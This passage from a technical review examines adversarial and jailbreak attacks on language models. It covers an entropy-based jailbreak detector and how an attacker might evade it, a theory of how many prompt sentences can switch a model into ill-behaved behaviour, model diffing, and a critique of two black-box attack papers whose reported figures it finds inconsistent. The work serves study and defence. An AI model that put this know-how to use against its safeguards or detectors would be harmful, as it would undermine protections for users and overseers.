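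On Llama 2, 79.6% of the detector's alarms came inside the attack text and the rest on harmless prompts. On a separate, smaller set for the same model, the detector caught 84% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 29% of the harmless prompts. If 4% of prompts were attacks and these rates held, only about one alarm in nine would be correct (own arithmetic). Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to pass to a slower safety classifier. In their simulation, this cut calls to one such classifier by 42%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%.

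All the attacks in these tests were optimised suffixes added to harmful requests, generated by five methods: GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. Some of these methods produce fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues list text placed before the request and instructions hidden in retrieved documents as future work. They also did not test reworded questions or inserted sentences like those in the two black-box papers.

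They also tested the detector on unfamiliar attack methods by setting the threshold on four of the five methods and testing on the fifth. F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the alternative's scores. Most of this drop probably comes from the smaller share of attacks among the prompts. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, the smaller set's detection rate of 84% and false positive rate of 29% would give an F1 of 0.51 (own arithmetic). The AUC, which does not depend on the mix of prompts, was 0.87 to 0.90 for unfamiliar methods with a slightly more sensitive setting.

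F1 on Llama 2 rose from 0.82 to 0.87 when the researchers accumulated the negative log-probability of each actual token instead of entropy. They kept entropy because the operator's instructions give it a natural baseline. Accumulation contributed more than the choice of signal, raising F1 by 0.12 to 0.14 over looking at tokens one by one.

The detector should be especially good at catching the sequences that Ko and colleagues produce. If W never returns to zero, it equals the number of tokens multiplied by the difference between their average entropy and the baseline, divided by the spread (own derivation). Maximising the average entropy of a fixed-length sequence therefore also maximises W. An attacker who only maximises the divergence from the clean answer has no reason to raise entropy within the prompt, and so may escape detection.

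### Text that separates two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the KL divergence between two distributions to explain why a prompt can undo a model's safety training. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊. Before any prompt, the probability of a text s is

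P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s),

where α is the weight of the ill-behaved component and may be tiny.

A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the probabilities of two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the weight of P₋ after prompt s is

αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)).

Text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore makes the model behave more like P₋. The attacker needs a prompt s with a small likelihood ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s).

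Whether such a prompt exists depends on how different the components are. Wolf and colleagues call P₋ β-distinguishable from P₊ if, after a text of any length drawn from P₋, the KL divergence between the two components' distributions over the next sentence is greater than β on average:

average over s drawn from P₋ of KL(P₋(·|s) || P₊(·|s)) > β.

By the chain rule, the average of ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) over texts of n sentences from P₋ is then more than nβ. At least one text must reach the average, so some text of about

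n = ln(1/ε)/β

sentences has a likelihood ratio of at most ε.

Suppose α is 0.001, β is 0.5 nats per sentence, and the attacker wants a ratio of one in a million. The prompt then needs ln(1,000,000)/0.5 ≈ 27.6, so about 28 sentences. The prior odds of the ill-behaved component are 0.001/0.999. Multiplying these odds by a million gives 1,001 to 1, or a weight of about 0.999 (own arithmetic).

The table shows how the weight grows if every sentence contributes exactly 0.5 nats. The last column gives an upper bound on the KL divergence from P₋ to the whole model. If P₋ has weight w, the model gives every next sentence at least w times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the divergence is at most −ln w (own calculations).

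| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component | Limit on KL from that component to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 7 | 0.032 | 3.44 |
| 14 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 28 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The model's behaviour barely changes for several sentences, then switches within a few more. The attacker is again reducing a divergence from a target, here a component that the model already contains. Reducing the component's prior weight α does little to prevent this, because the required length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. Making α a thousand times smaller would add ln(1000)/0.5, or about 14 sentences.

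The main theorem extends this to behaviour. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 for very bad and +1 for very good, and assume that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. To bring the model's average score below γ + τ, the attacker needs at most

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4)

sentences. (The paper calls the tolerance τ ε, but it is not the likelihood ratio above.) With τ = 0.01, the example needs 26 sentences (own arithmetic).

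Some defences make the required prompt longer. If the operator generates m replies and shows the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another ln(m)/β sentences, which is about nine for 100 replies in the example. Well-behaved instructions at the start also force the attacker to add text, roughly in proportion to the instructions' length. In a conversation, the model's early polite replies become part of the prompt and count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them.

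### Assumptions and objections

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The strong assumptions are that P₋ stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt and that the two components never become hard to tell apart. A model might instead have a component that behaves badly in some contexts and well in others. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is only one way to model this. As evidence for it, they cite the separate clusters that embeddings of well-behaved and ill-behaved text form in Llama models. They also extend the result to components whose divergence shrinks gradually as the prompt grows, though the required length then depends differently on α.

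An attacker also can't extract P₋ from a real model. Wolf and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 (13B) Chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of P₋. They drew sentences from this copy and gave them to the original model as a prompt. The original's output moved towards the copy's and became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the fall in KL divergence. Adding a standard set of instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. These results support the mechanism, but they cover only small models and two mild behaviours, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration.

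The parameter values are less certain. Across both behaviours, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30, which puts the prior weight between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. For disagreeableness, they measured a β of about 20 by comparing the two models directly, but their estimate of three sentences implies β is at most 30/3 = 10 (own arithmetic). They warn that the fitted values are approximate because the copy is not a true component of the original.

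The existence proof guarantees only one suitable text, which might be impossible to find. The researchers also prove that most texts drawn from P₋ will work if they are long enough and the log-likelihood ratio does not vary too much. The length must exceed both twice the bound in the main theorem and 4σ²/(β²δ), where σ² limits the variance per sentence and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With their measured values of σ² = 50 and β = 20, and δ = 0.1, the second threshold is five sentences (my calculation).

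The theory also covers only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a definite score. Wolf and colleagues reply that the unit could be a paragraph instead, with different values of α and β. That would cover longer replies, but they accept that the scores would still be a simplification.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour less likely (a smaller α) but also easier to distinguish (a larger β), and so easier for a prompt to trigger. The estimated β was five times smaller for the base model, which had no safety training, than for the chat model. Because the required prompt length depends on ln(1/α)/β, safety training could even shorten the prompt needed.

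### Ranking tokens by the divergence between two models

The theory treats all differences between P₋ and P₊ alike, whether in behaviour or punctuation. A test in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) gives some idea of which differences produce a large KL divergence in practice. Model diffing is the search for behavioural differences between two models, such as successive versions of the same product.

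They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One version answered prompts from real users, and both versions then processed these answers. At each token position, the researchers calculated

KL / (H₁ + H₂),

where KL is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, estimated from the 20 most probable tokens, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies. The division favours positions where both versions are confident but disagree. For example, the distributions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) have a KL divergence of 4.45 nats and a score of about 20. The distributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) have a divergence of 0.46 nats and a score of only 0.18 (own arithmetic).

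The researchers generated 20 short continuations from each version at the highest-scoring positions and asked another language model to describe the differences. Most were differences in formatting or minor changes in wording. For example, one version put double dollar signs around a formula where the other used single ones, and one marked options as headings where the other used bold type. Kempf and colleagues suggest that methods based on single tokens may be inherently poor at finding broader differences.

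The scoring rule may have contributed to this result. Formatting habits are often nearly fixed, so where two versions have different habits, each confidently predicts a different token. A change in tone or in willingness to give risky advice could shift many tokens slightly, and none of them would rank highly. The two versions may also differ mainly in formatting and style. The study's other methods, which compared whole replies, found mostly such differences too, including a rise in replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. The reported KL results cover only this pair, so they do not show whether the ranking would have found the harmful advice that the other methods detected in a deliberately altered model.

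Formatting could also account for part of the β that Wolf and colleagues measured, because fine-tuning a copy to be disagreeable may change its style. If the model were a true mixture, this would not matter, because a prompt that imitated only the style of P₋ would still raise that component's weight and make bad behaviour more likely. In a real model, style and behaviour can vary separately, so a prompt could match the style and greatly lower the estimated likelihood ratio while the model continued to behave well.

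## What the black-box experiments measured

Neither black-box paper reports the KL divergence that its attack texts produce. In both, Zhang and colleagues treat a high success rate as evidence that their method works. Success rates support maximising divergence as an objective only if the altered questions still have the same correct answers and texts chosen using the theory succeed more often than similar texts chosen without it.

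### Success rates

For G2PIA, Zhang and colleagues drew 300 questions at random from each of four datasets: GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia passages) and a set of questions from web forums. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sentence for each question, and the attack added it to the end of the question. The table gives the printed success rates for the seven victim models, all released by early 2024.

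| Victim | GSM8K | Web questions | SQuAD 2.0 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 48.47% | 57.19% | 79.50% | 44.87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.60% | 42.42% | 81.46% | 29.72% |
| GPT-4 | 45.48% | 37.12% | 72.58% | 32.00% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.81% | 32.80% | 69.34% | 26.49% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 38.69% | 49.10% | 52.13% | 33.90% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 28.33% | 38.40% | 44.33% | 36.75% |
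| Llama 2 (70B) | 29.36% | 31.47% | 56.31% | 24.14% |

Each attack success rate covers only the questions the model answered correctly before the attack, so the rates for different models aren't directly comparable. On GSM8K, the attack succeeded less often on all three Llama models than on GPT-4, but the Llama models had also answered far fewer questions correctly, and those were probably the easier ones.

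Zhang and colleagues compare G2PIA with six existing attacks on SQuAD and MATH. Its clearest advantage is over Stress Test and CheckList, which also don't query the victim model. Their success rates on SQuAD were 1.78% and 3.64%, against 79.50% for G2PIA. But TextFooler, which does use queries, reached 78.59%. On MATH, G2PIA reached 44.87% and the next best attack, BertAttack, reached 33.46%. However, the model answered only 64 of the 300 clean questions correctly (21.33%), so the difference has a margin of error of about 17 points (own arithmetic). The G2PIA figures in this comparison are those for text-davinci-003. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the printed rate for MATH is 29.72%, below BertAttack's.

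The Target-driven Attack paper tests both versions of its method, synonym replacement and misleading text, on five models and eight datasets, again with 300 questions from each dataset. The table gives the results for the two GPT models. Brackets contain the success rate calculated for this report from the printed accuracies, wherever it differs from the printed success rate by more than one point.

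| Dataset | Synonyms, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Synonyms, GPT-4 Turbo | Misleading text, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misleading text, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.57% | 44.19% | 61.72% (48.55%) | 45.87% (32.65%) |
| Web questions | 44.19% | 38.87% (47.30%) | 59.83% | 61.10% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.16% | 58.44% | 84.19% | 68.78% |
| MATH | 31.72% | 27.59% | 38.32% (77.56%) | 36.80% (72.59%) |
| Commonsense QA | 51.09% | 39.98% | 69.05% (48.73%) | 65.46% (30.58%) |
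| StrategyQA | 27.14% | 35.17% | 24.14% | 23.05% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 18.67% | 22.96% | 20.28% | 19.42% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 43.41% | 47.44% | 67.03% | 64.39% |

The success rates also depend on the question format. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so an attack that reduced the model to guessing would succeed only about half the time. Commonsense QA questions have five options, so the same attack would succeed about 80% of the time.

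### Checking the tables

Attack success rate should equal 1 minus the ratio of attack accuracy to clean accuracy. In the G2PIA results above, 25 of the 28 rates are within half a point of this value, and the other three are off by 3 to 5 points. In the Target-driven Attack paper, 14 of the 80 rates are off by 8 to 39 points (own arithmetic).

For the misleading text, each of the five models has the same attack accuracy on GSM8K and Commonsense QA (40.04%, 57.48%, 34.20%, 45.00% and 47.30%). The three Llama figures are consistent with the printed success rates for GSM8K but not with those for Commonsense QA, so someone probably copied the column from the first dataset to the second, which would explain some of these errors. The GPT figures are inconsistent with the printed success rates for both datasets. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a fall in accuracy from 77.82% to 40.04% implies a success rate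 of 48.55%, not the printed 61.72%.

The errors on MATH affect Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 is more robust on objective questions, such as mathematics problems, than on SQuAD. The printed rates for the misleading text support this suggestion, at 36.80% on MATH and 68.78% on SQuAD. But the printed accuracies imply a rate of 72.59% on MATH, which would make GPT-4 slightly easier to attack on MATH than on SQuAD.

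In the comparison with other attacks, both papers list attack accuracies on MATH for the same six existing methods, and each method's two figures differ only in the first digit. BertAttack's is 14.82% in the G2PIA paper and 44.82% in the later one, TextFooler's goes from 16.80% to 46.80%, and CheckList's from 16.90% to 36.90%. Separate measurements would almost never agree in this way, and the later paper does not explain the pattern. On SQuAD, the six attack accuracies are the same in both papers, so the researchers apparently reused them.

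The later paper's synonym attack also does much better in this comparison than in the main results, with success rates of 71.51% on GSM8K and 81.48% on MATH, compared with 45.57% and 31.72% in the table above. According to a footnote, the comparison uses "chatgpt 3.5" instead of the GPT-3.5 Turbo version tested elsewhere, but the clean accuracy on GSM8K is 77.82% for both. With the lower success rates, the synonym attack would rank below four of the six existing methods on GSM8K and below all six on MATH. Even with the higher published figures, TextFooler and DeepWordBug beat the misleading text on GSM8K, although Zhang and colleagues write that both of their strategies achieve the best results.

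The clean accuracies raise doubts about which questions the models answered. Models from the GPT-3.5 family score 21.33% on MATH in the G2PIA paper, and 72.30% and 89.16% in different parts of the later one. Llama 2 (70B) scores 94.67% in both papers, more than four times GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in the first. Both papers describe GSM8K as a training resource of 800 billion words, although it contains a few thousand school problems. Some accuracies can't come from a single run on 300 questions. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 72.12% on GSM8K falls between the 72.00% that 216 correct answers would give and the 72.33% that 217 would give (own arithmetic). An average over several runs could give such a figure, but neither paper mentions repeated runs.

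Individual success rates, especially in the later paper, are therefore unreliable. The broader finding that added or altered text often makes these models answer wrongly is easier to believe, because it appears across many models and datasets. It does not establish whether the wrong answers have anything to do with KL divergence.

### What the ablations test

Only the G2PIA paper includes ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The table gives the success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

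| Version | GSM8K | Web questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.60% | 42.42% |
| Sentence inserted at a random position | 29.18% | 14.20% |
| Subject, verb and object replaced at random | 18.33% | 11.49% |

These gaps are too large to be sampling error, so the way G2PIA constructs and places its sentence matters, though the reason is less clear. The full method keeps the original subject and limits how far the verb and object can differ from the originals, while the last version replaces all three with random synonyms. The last version may therefore produce sentences that are less related to the question and less likely to affect a model's answer. The paper does not specify whether these sentences still had to meet the cosine condition.

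The result for random positions is hard to reconcile with an appendix where Zhang and colleagues say, based on a single question, that the position makes little difference. Perhaps the random version often splits a sentence of the question in two, which a model might treat as an obvious mistake.

A second set of tests varies the required cosine between the embeddings of the inserted sentence and the question. With the limit on the change in meaning fixed at 0.2, the success rate on GSM8K rises from 25.82% at a cosine of 0.1 to 46.35% at 0.5, then falls to 39.64% at 0.9. The exact peak is uncertain because the rates at cosines from 0.4 to 0.7 are within five points of one another, and each has a margin of error of about seven points (own arithmetic).

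As explained earlier, the theory gives no reason to prefer a cosine of 0.5, although Zhang and colleagues present the peak there as confirmation of it. If the covariance is the identity matrix, the theory predicts that the lowest cosine tested, 0.1, would work best, but it did worst. A simpler explanation for the peak is that a model can dismiss a sentence unrelated to the question, while a sentence that nearly repeats the question adds nothing misleading.

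The caption for the same tests gives a meaning limit of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.5 as the best combination, but the table shows a higher success rate, 47.60%, for a limit of 0.1. The main results also use the 47.60% figure, although the text gives 0.2 as the default limit. The difference of 1.25 points is negligible. It matters more that the researchers chose the cosine by looking at GPT-3.5's answers to GSM8K questions, because this means they had to query a model to set up an attack that otherwise needs no queries.

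Neither paper includes the control suggested earlier, a text picked at random from the same pool of candidates. For G2PIA, that would mean inserting the first sentence the assistant model writes, regardless of its cosine similarity. The later paper also never replaces its estimated covariance with the identity matrix, so its experiments don't show whether the estimate helps.

### Transfer between models

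Both papers use attack texts generated by one model to attack another. In the G2PIA paper and for the synonym attack, texts from GPT-4 Turbo transferred best, and Llama 2 (7B) was the easiest model to attack. For the misleading text, success on other models depended little on how strong the models were. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the templates provide such a strong context.

It is unclear what these tests measure, because neither method uses the victim model to construct the text. In the synonym attack, every victim should receive the same text, apart from differences caused by the random start. The researchers may have kept only the texts that fooled model A and then tried those on model B. In that case, a high transfer rate shows that the two models fail on the same questions. The texts that fooled GPT-4 Turbo could transfer best because a text that fools a strong model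 usually fools weaker ones too.

### The cobbler question

The G2PIA paper gives one example in which readers can check whether the question kept its meaning. A cobbler mends three pairs of shoes an hour. He works eight hours a day from Monday to Thursday and three hours on Friday, so he mends 3 × (4 × 8 + 3) = 105 pairs a week. The attack adds a sentence saying that the cobbler "obviates the need to go to the office on Friday". The model gives six answers with this sentence in various places: 104, 96, 96, 92, 88 and 96. Zhang and colleagues count all six as successful attacks.

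If the cobbler doesn't work on Friday, the correct answer is 3 × 32 = 96. Half of the answers listed as successful attacks are therefore correct on one reading of the altered question. This includes the answer to the version with the sentence at the end, where G2PIA normally puts it.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the sentence is only noise. They argue that cobblers mend shoes in the street or in their own shops, not in offices, and that a cobbler who doesn't have to go to the office could still serve customers in the street on Friday morning. They conclude that a model as robust as a human would ignore the sentence and answer 105.

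The reply is partly right. The question still states that he works on Friday from 8 to 11, so 105 is the best answer on a strict reading. But many people would take "the office" to mean his place of work and read the new sentence as a correction to his schedule, particularly in a school problem, where most details are meant to be used. If cobblers have no offices, the sentence is also odd, and readers usually look for an interpretation that makes an odd sentence relevant. An answer of 96 is therefore better evidence that the sentence changed the question than that the model failed to understand it.

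The other three answers are wrong on either reading. None is a multiple of 3, so no whole number of hours could produce them. These look like real errors, though the paper does not report how often the model makes similar errors on the clean question.

The sentence also doesn't follow G2PIA's method. It lacks the random number that the method is supposed to include, and "obviates" is not really a synonym of "mends". The method limits the change in meaning by comparing single words, which would not show that a sentence cancels a day's work.

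The Target-driven Attack paper uses the same question with three of its misleading passages. One passage tells the model to play a comic character, and the model answers 501. After another, the table lists the answer as "None" but still counts the attack as a success. These passages give the model a different task, so a wrong or missing answer may simply mean the model followed the new instructions. Yet the paper describes its approach as not inserting manually specified attack instructions.

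This question shows that the researchers' scoring doesn't exclude successes in which the meaning changed. One example isn't enough to estimate what share of successes across the experiments are like this. For that, people would have to solve a sample of the altered questions without seeing the original answers.

### Experiments that did measure the divergence

In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025), Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi report the KL divergence between a model's outputs on original and attack prompts. They trained small three-layer models on simple stories. One model was trained normally, and six variants were also trained to reconstruct parts of their input from the gradients of their loss. They then used GCG, the token-swapping search described earlier, to find nonsensical prompts that made a story's original continuation more probable.

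The attacker wants to change the input but keep the output, which is the opposite of the aim in the black-box papers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the average divergence, which Gabrielli and colleagues computed only for the successful attacks. "Value" and "direction" refer to two ways of using the gradients.

| Training | Attack success rate | KL, original to attack |
|---|---|---|
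| Ordinary | 95.9% | 2.19 |
| Reconstruct every token, value | 88.1% | 2.23 |
| Reconstruct masked tokens, value | 0.8% | 54.19 |
| Reconstruct first token, value | 85.0% | 2.44 |
| Reconstruct every token, direction | 82.8% | 2.47 |
| Reconstruct masked tokens, direction | 85.5% | 2.23 |
| Reconstruct first token, direction | 89.3% | 2.44 |

Gabrielli and colleagues regard a higher divergence as better because it means that the model distinguishes nonsense from the real prompt. In the black-box papers, the attacker wants a higher divergence. These interpretations are compatible because the attacks have different goals, but a divergence alone does not indicate whether a model is robust.

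An attack can produce a substantial divergence while making the original continuation more probable, even though an untargeted attacker wants to suppress that text. In the ordinary model, the output distribution moved by 2.19 under attack, but the loss on the original continuation fell from 13.28 to 10.97, which made the continuation about ten times as probable (own arithmetic).

A loss of 13.28 must be a sum over several tokens, since guessing evenly among the model's 2,048 tokens would give a loss of only 7.62 nats per token. At the model's usual loss of 1.58 nats per token, it corresponds to about eight tokens. If the divergence is also a sum over these tokens, it averages only about 0.26 nats per token (own arithmetic), but the paper doesn't state whether the divergence is a sum or an average.

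The value of 54.19 comes from the very few attacks that succeeded on that variant, so a few extreme cases could account for it. The other values are close together and have no error estimates. The table leaves out every failed attack, so it can't be used to tell whether divergence predicts success.

A single example from *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that an attack need not produce an unusually large divergence. During a GCG attack on Llama 2, the divergence between the output and the average output for harmless prompts stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, while individual harmless prompts ranged from 0.03 to 0.62. These figures are not comparable with those above because the reference is an average over other prompts.

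### An experiment that would test the objective

Non-exhaustive searches found no independent replication of either black-box method and no test on current models. Xu and Parhi include G2PIA in their survey of attacks, and the conference version of Target-driven Attack had four citations in Scopus by August 2026. Repeating the original experiments on newer models would show whether the attack texts still work, but explaining why they work would require measuring the divergence.

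A suitable target would be a current model with public weights, so that researchers can compute its probabilities. They would choose questions with one checkable answer, ask each perhaps 20 times at a fixed temperature without an attack, and keep those that the model always answers correctly. They would then rerun these questions, again without an attack, to measure how often the model still errs.

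For each question, the method's own generator would produce about 50 texts, which should be similar in length and go in the same place in the prompt. People who haven't seen the model's answers would solve every altered question, and the researchers would discard any text that changes the correct answer or makes it unclear. In the cobbler example, this step would probably remove the sentence about Friday.

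The model would then answer every remaining version several times. For each version, the researchers would record the error rate, the KL divergence over whole replies and over final answers alone, and the drop in the correct answer's probability. The sampling method of Amini and colleagues, described earlier, estimates the divergence over whole replies. The table lists the comparisons to make within each question's pool.

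| Comparison | What a clear difference would establish |
|---|---|
| Error rate of the text the method selects, against the average of the pool | The selection rule improves the attack |
| KL divergence of the selected text, against the average of the pool | The rule finds texts with a larger divergence |
| Error rate of texts with high divergence, against those with low divergence | A larger divergence goes with more wrong answers |
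| KL divergence and the fall in the correct answer's probability, as predictors of errors | One of them is the better objective |

Comparing texts within each question matters because some questions are much easier to disturb than others. When the model is nearly undecided on a question, almost any edit could raise both the divergence and the error rate. The two would then correlate across questions even if choosing the text with the largest divergence had no benefit.

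If the selected text does no better than the average, the embeddings and the covariance contribute nothing, and the generator accounts for the success. If the selected text causes more errors but has no larger divergence, the rule works for some reason other than the one the papers give. If texts with a high measured divergence cause more errors but the computed vector fails to find them, the objective is sound even though the rule fails.

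The pool should also include harmless rewordings, which can produce a large divergence just by changing the style of the reply. Comparing the divergence over whole replies with the divergence over final answers would show how much comes from style.

The original sample size would be too small to detect modest differences. With 300 questions per group and success rates near 50%, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and halving this margin would take 1,200 questions per group (own arithmetic). Using the same questions for every selection rule would reduce the number needed.

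*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) is a useful example of how to report the results. Its attack replaces up to five words and uses the victim model's stated confidence to decide which changes to keep. The paper reports the success rate, how similar the altered text is to the original, how natural it is, and how many queries the attack made. The experiments also set the temperature close to zero, which removes most of the random variation between runs. Automatic similarity scores can't replace the human check because they can miss a small change that alters the correct answer.
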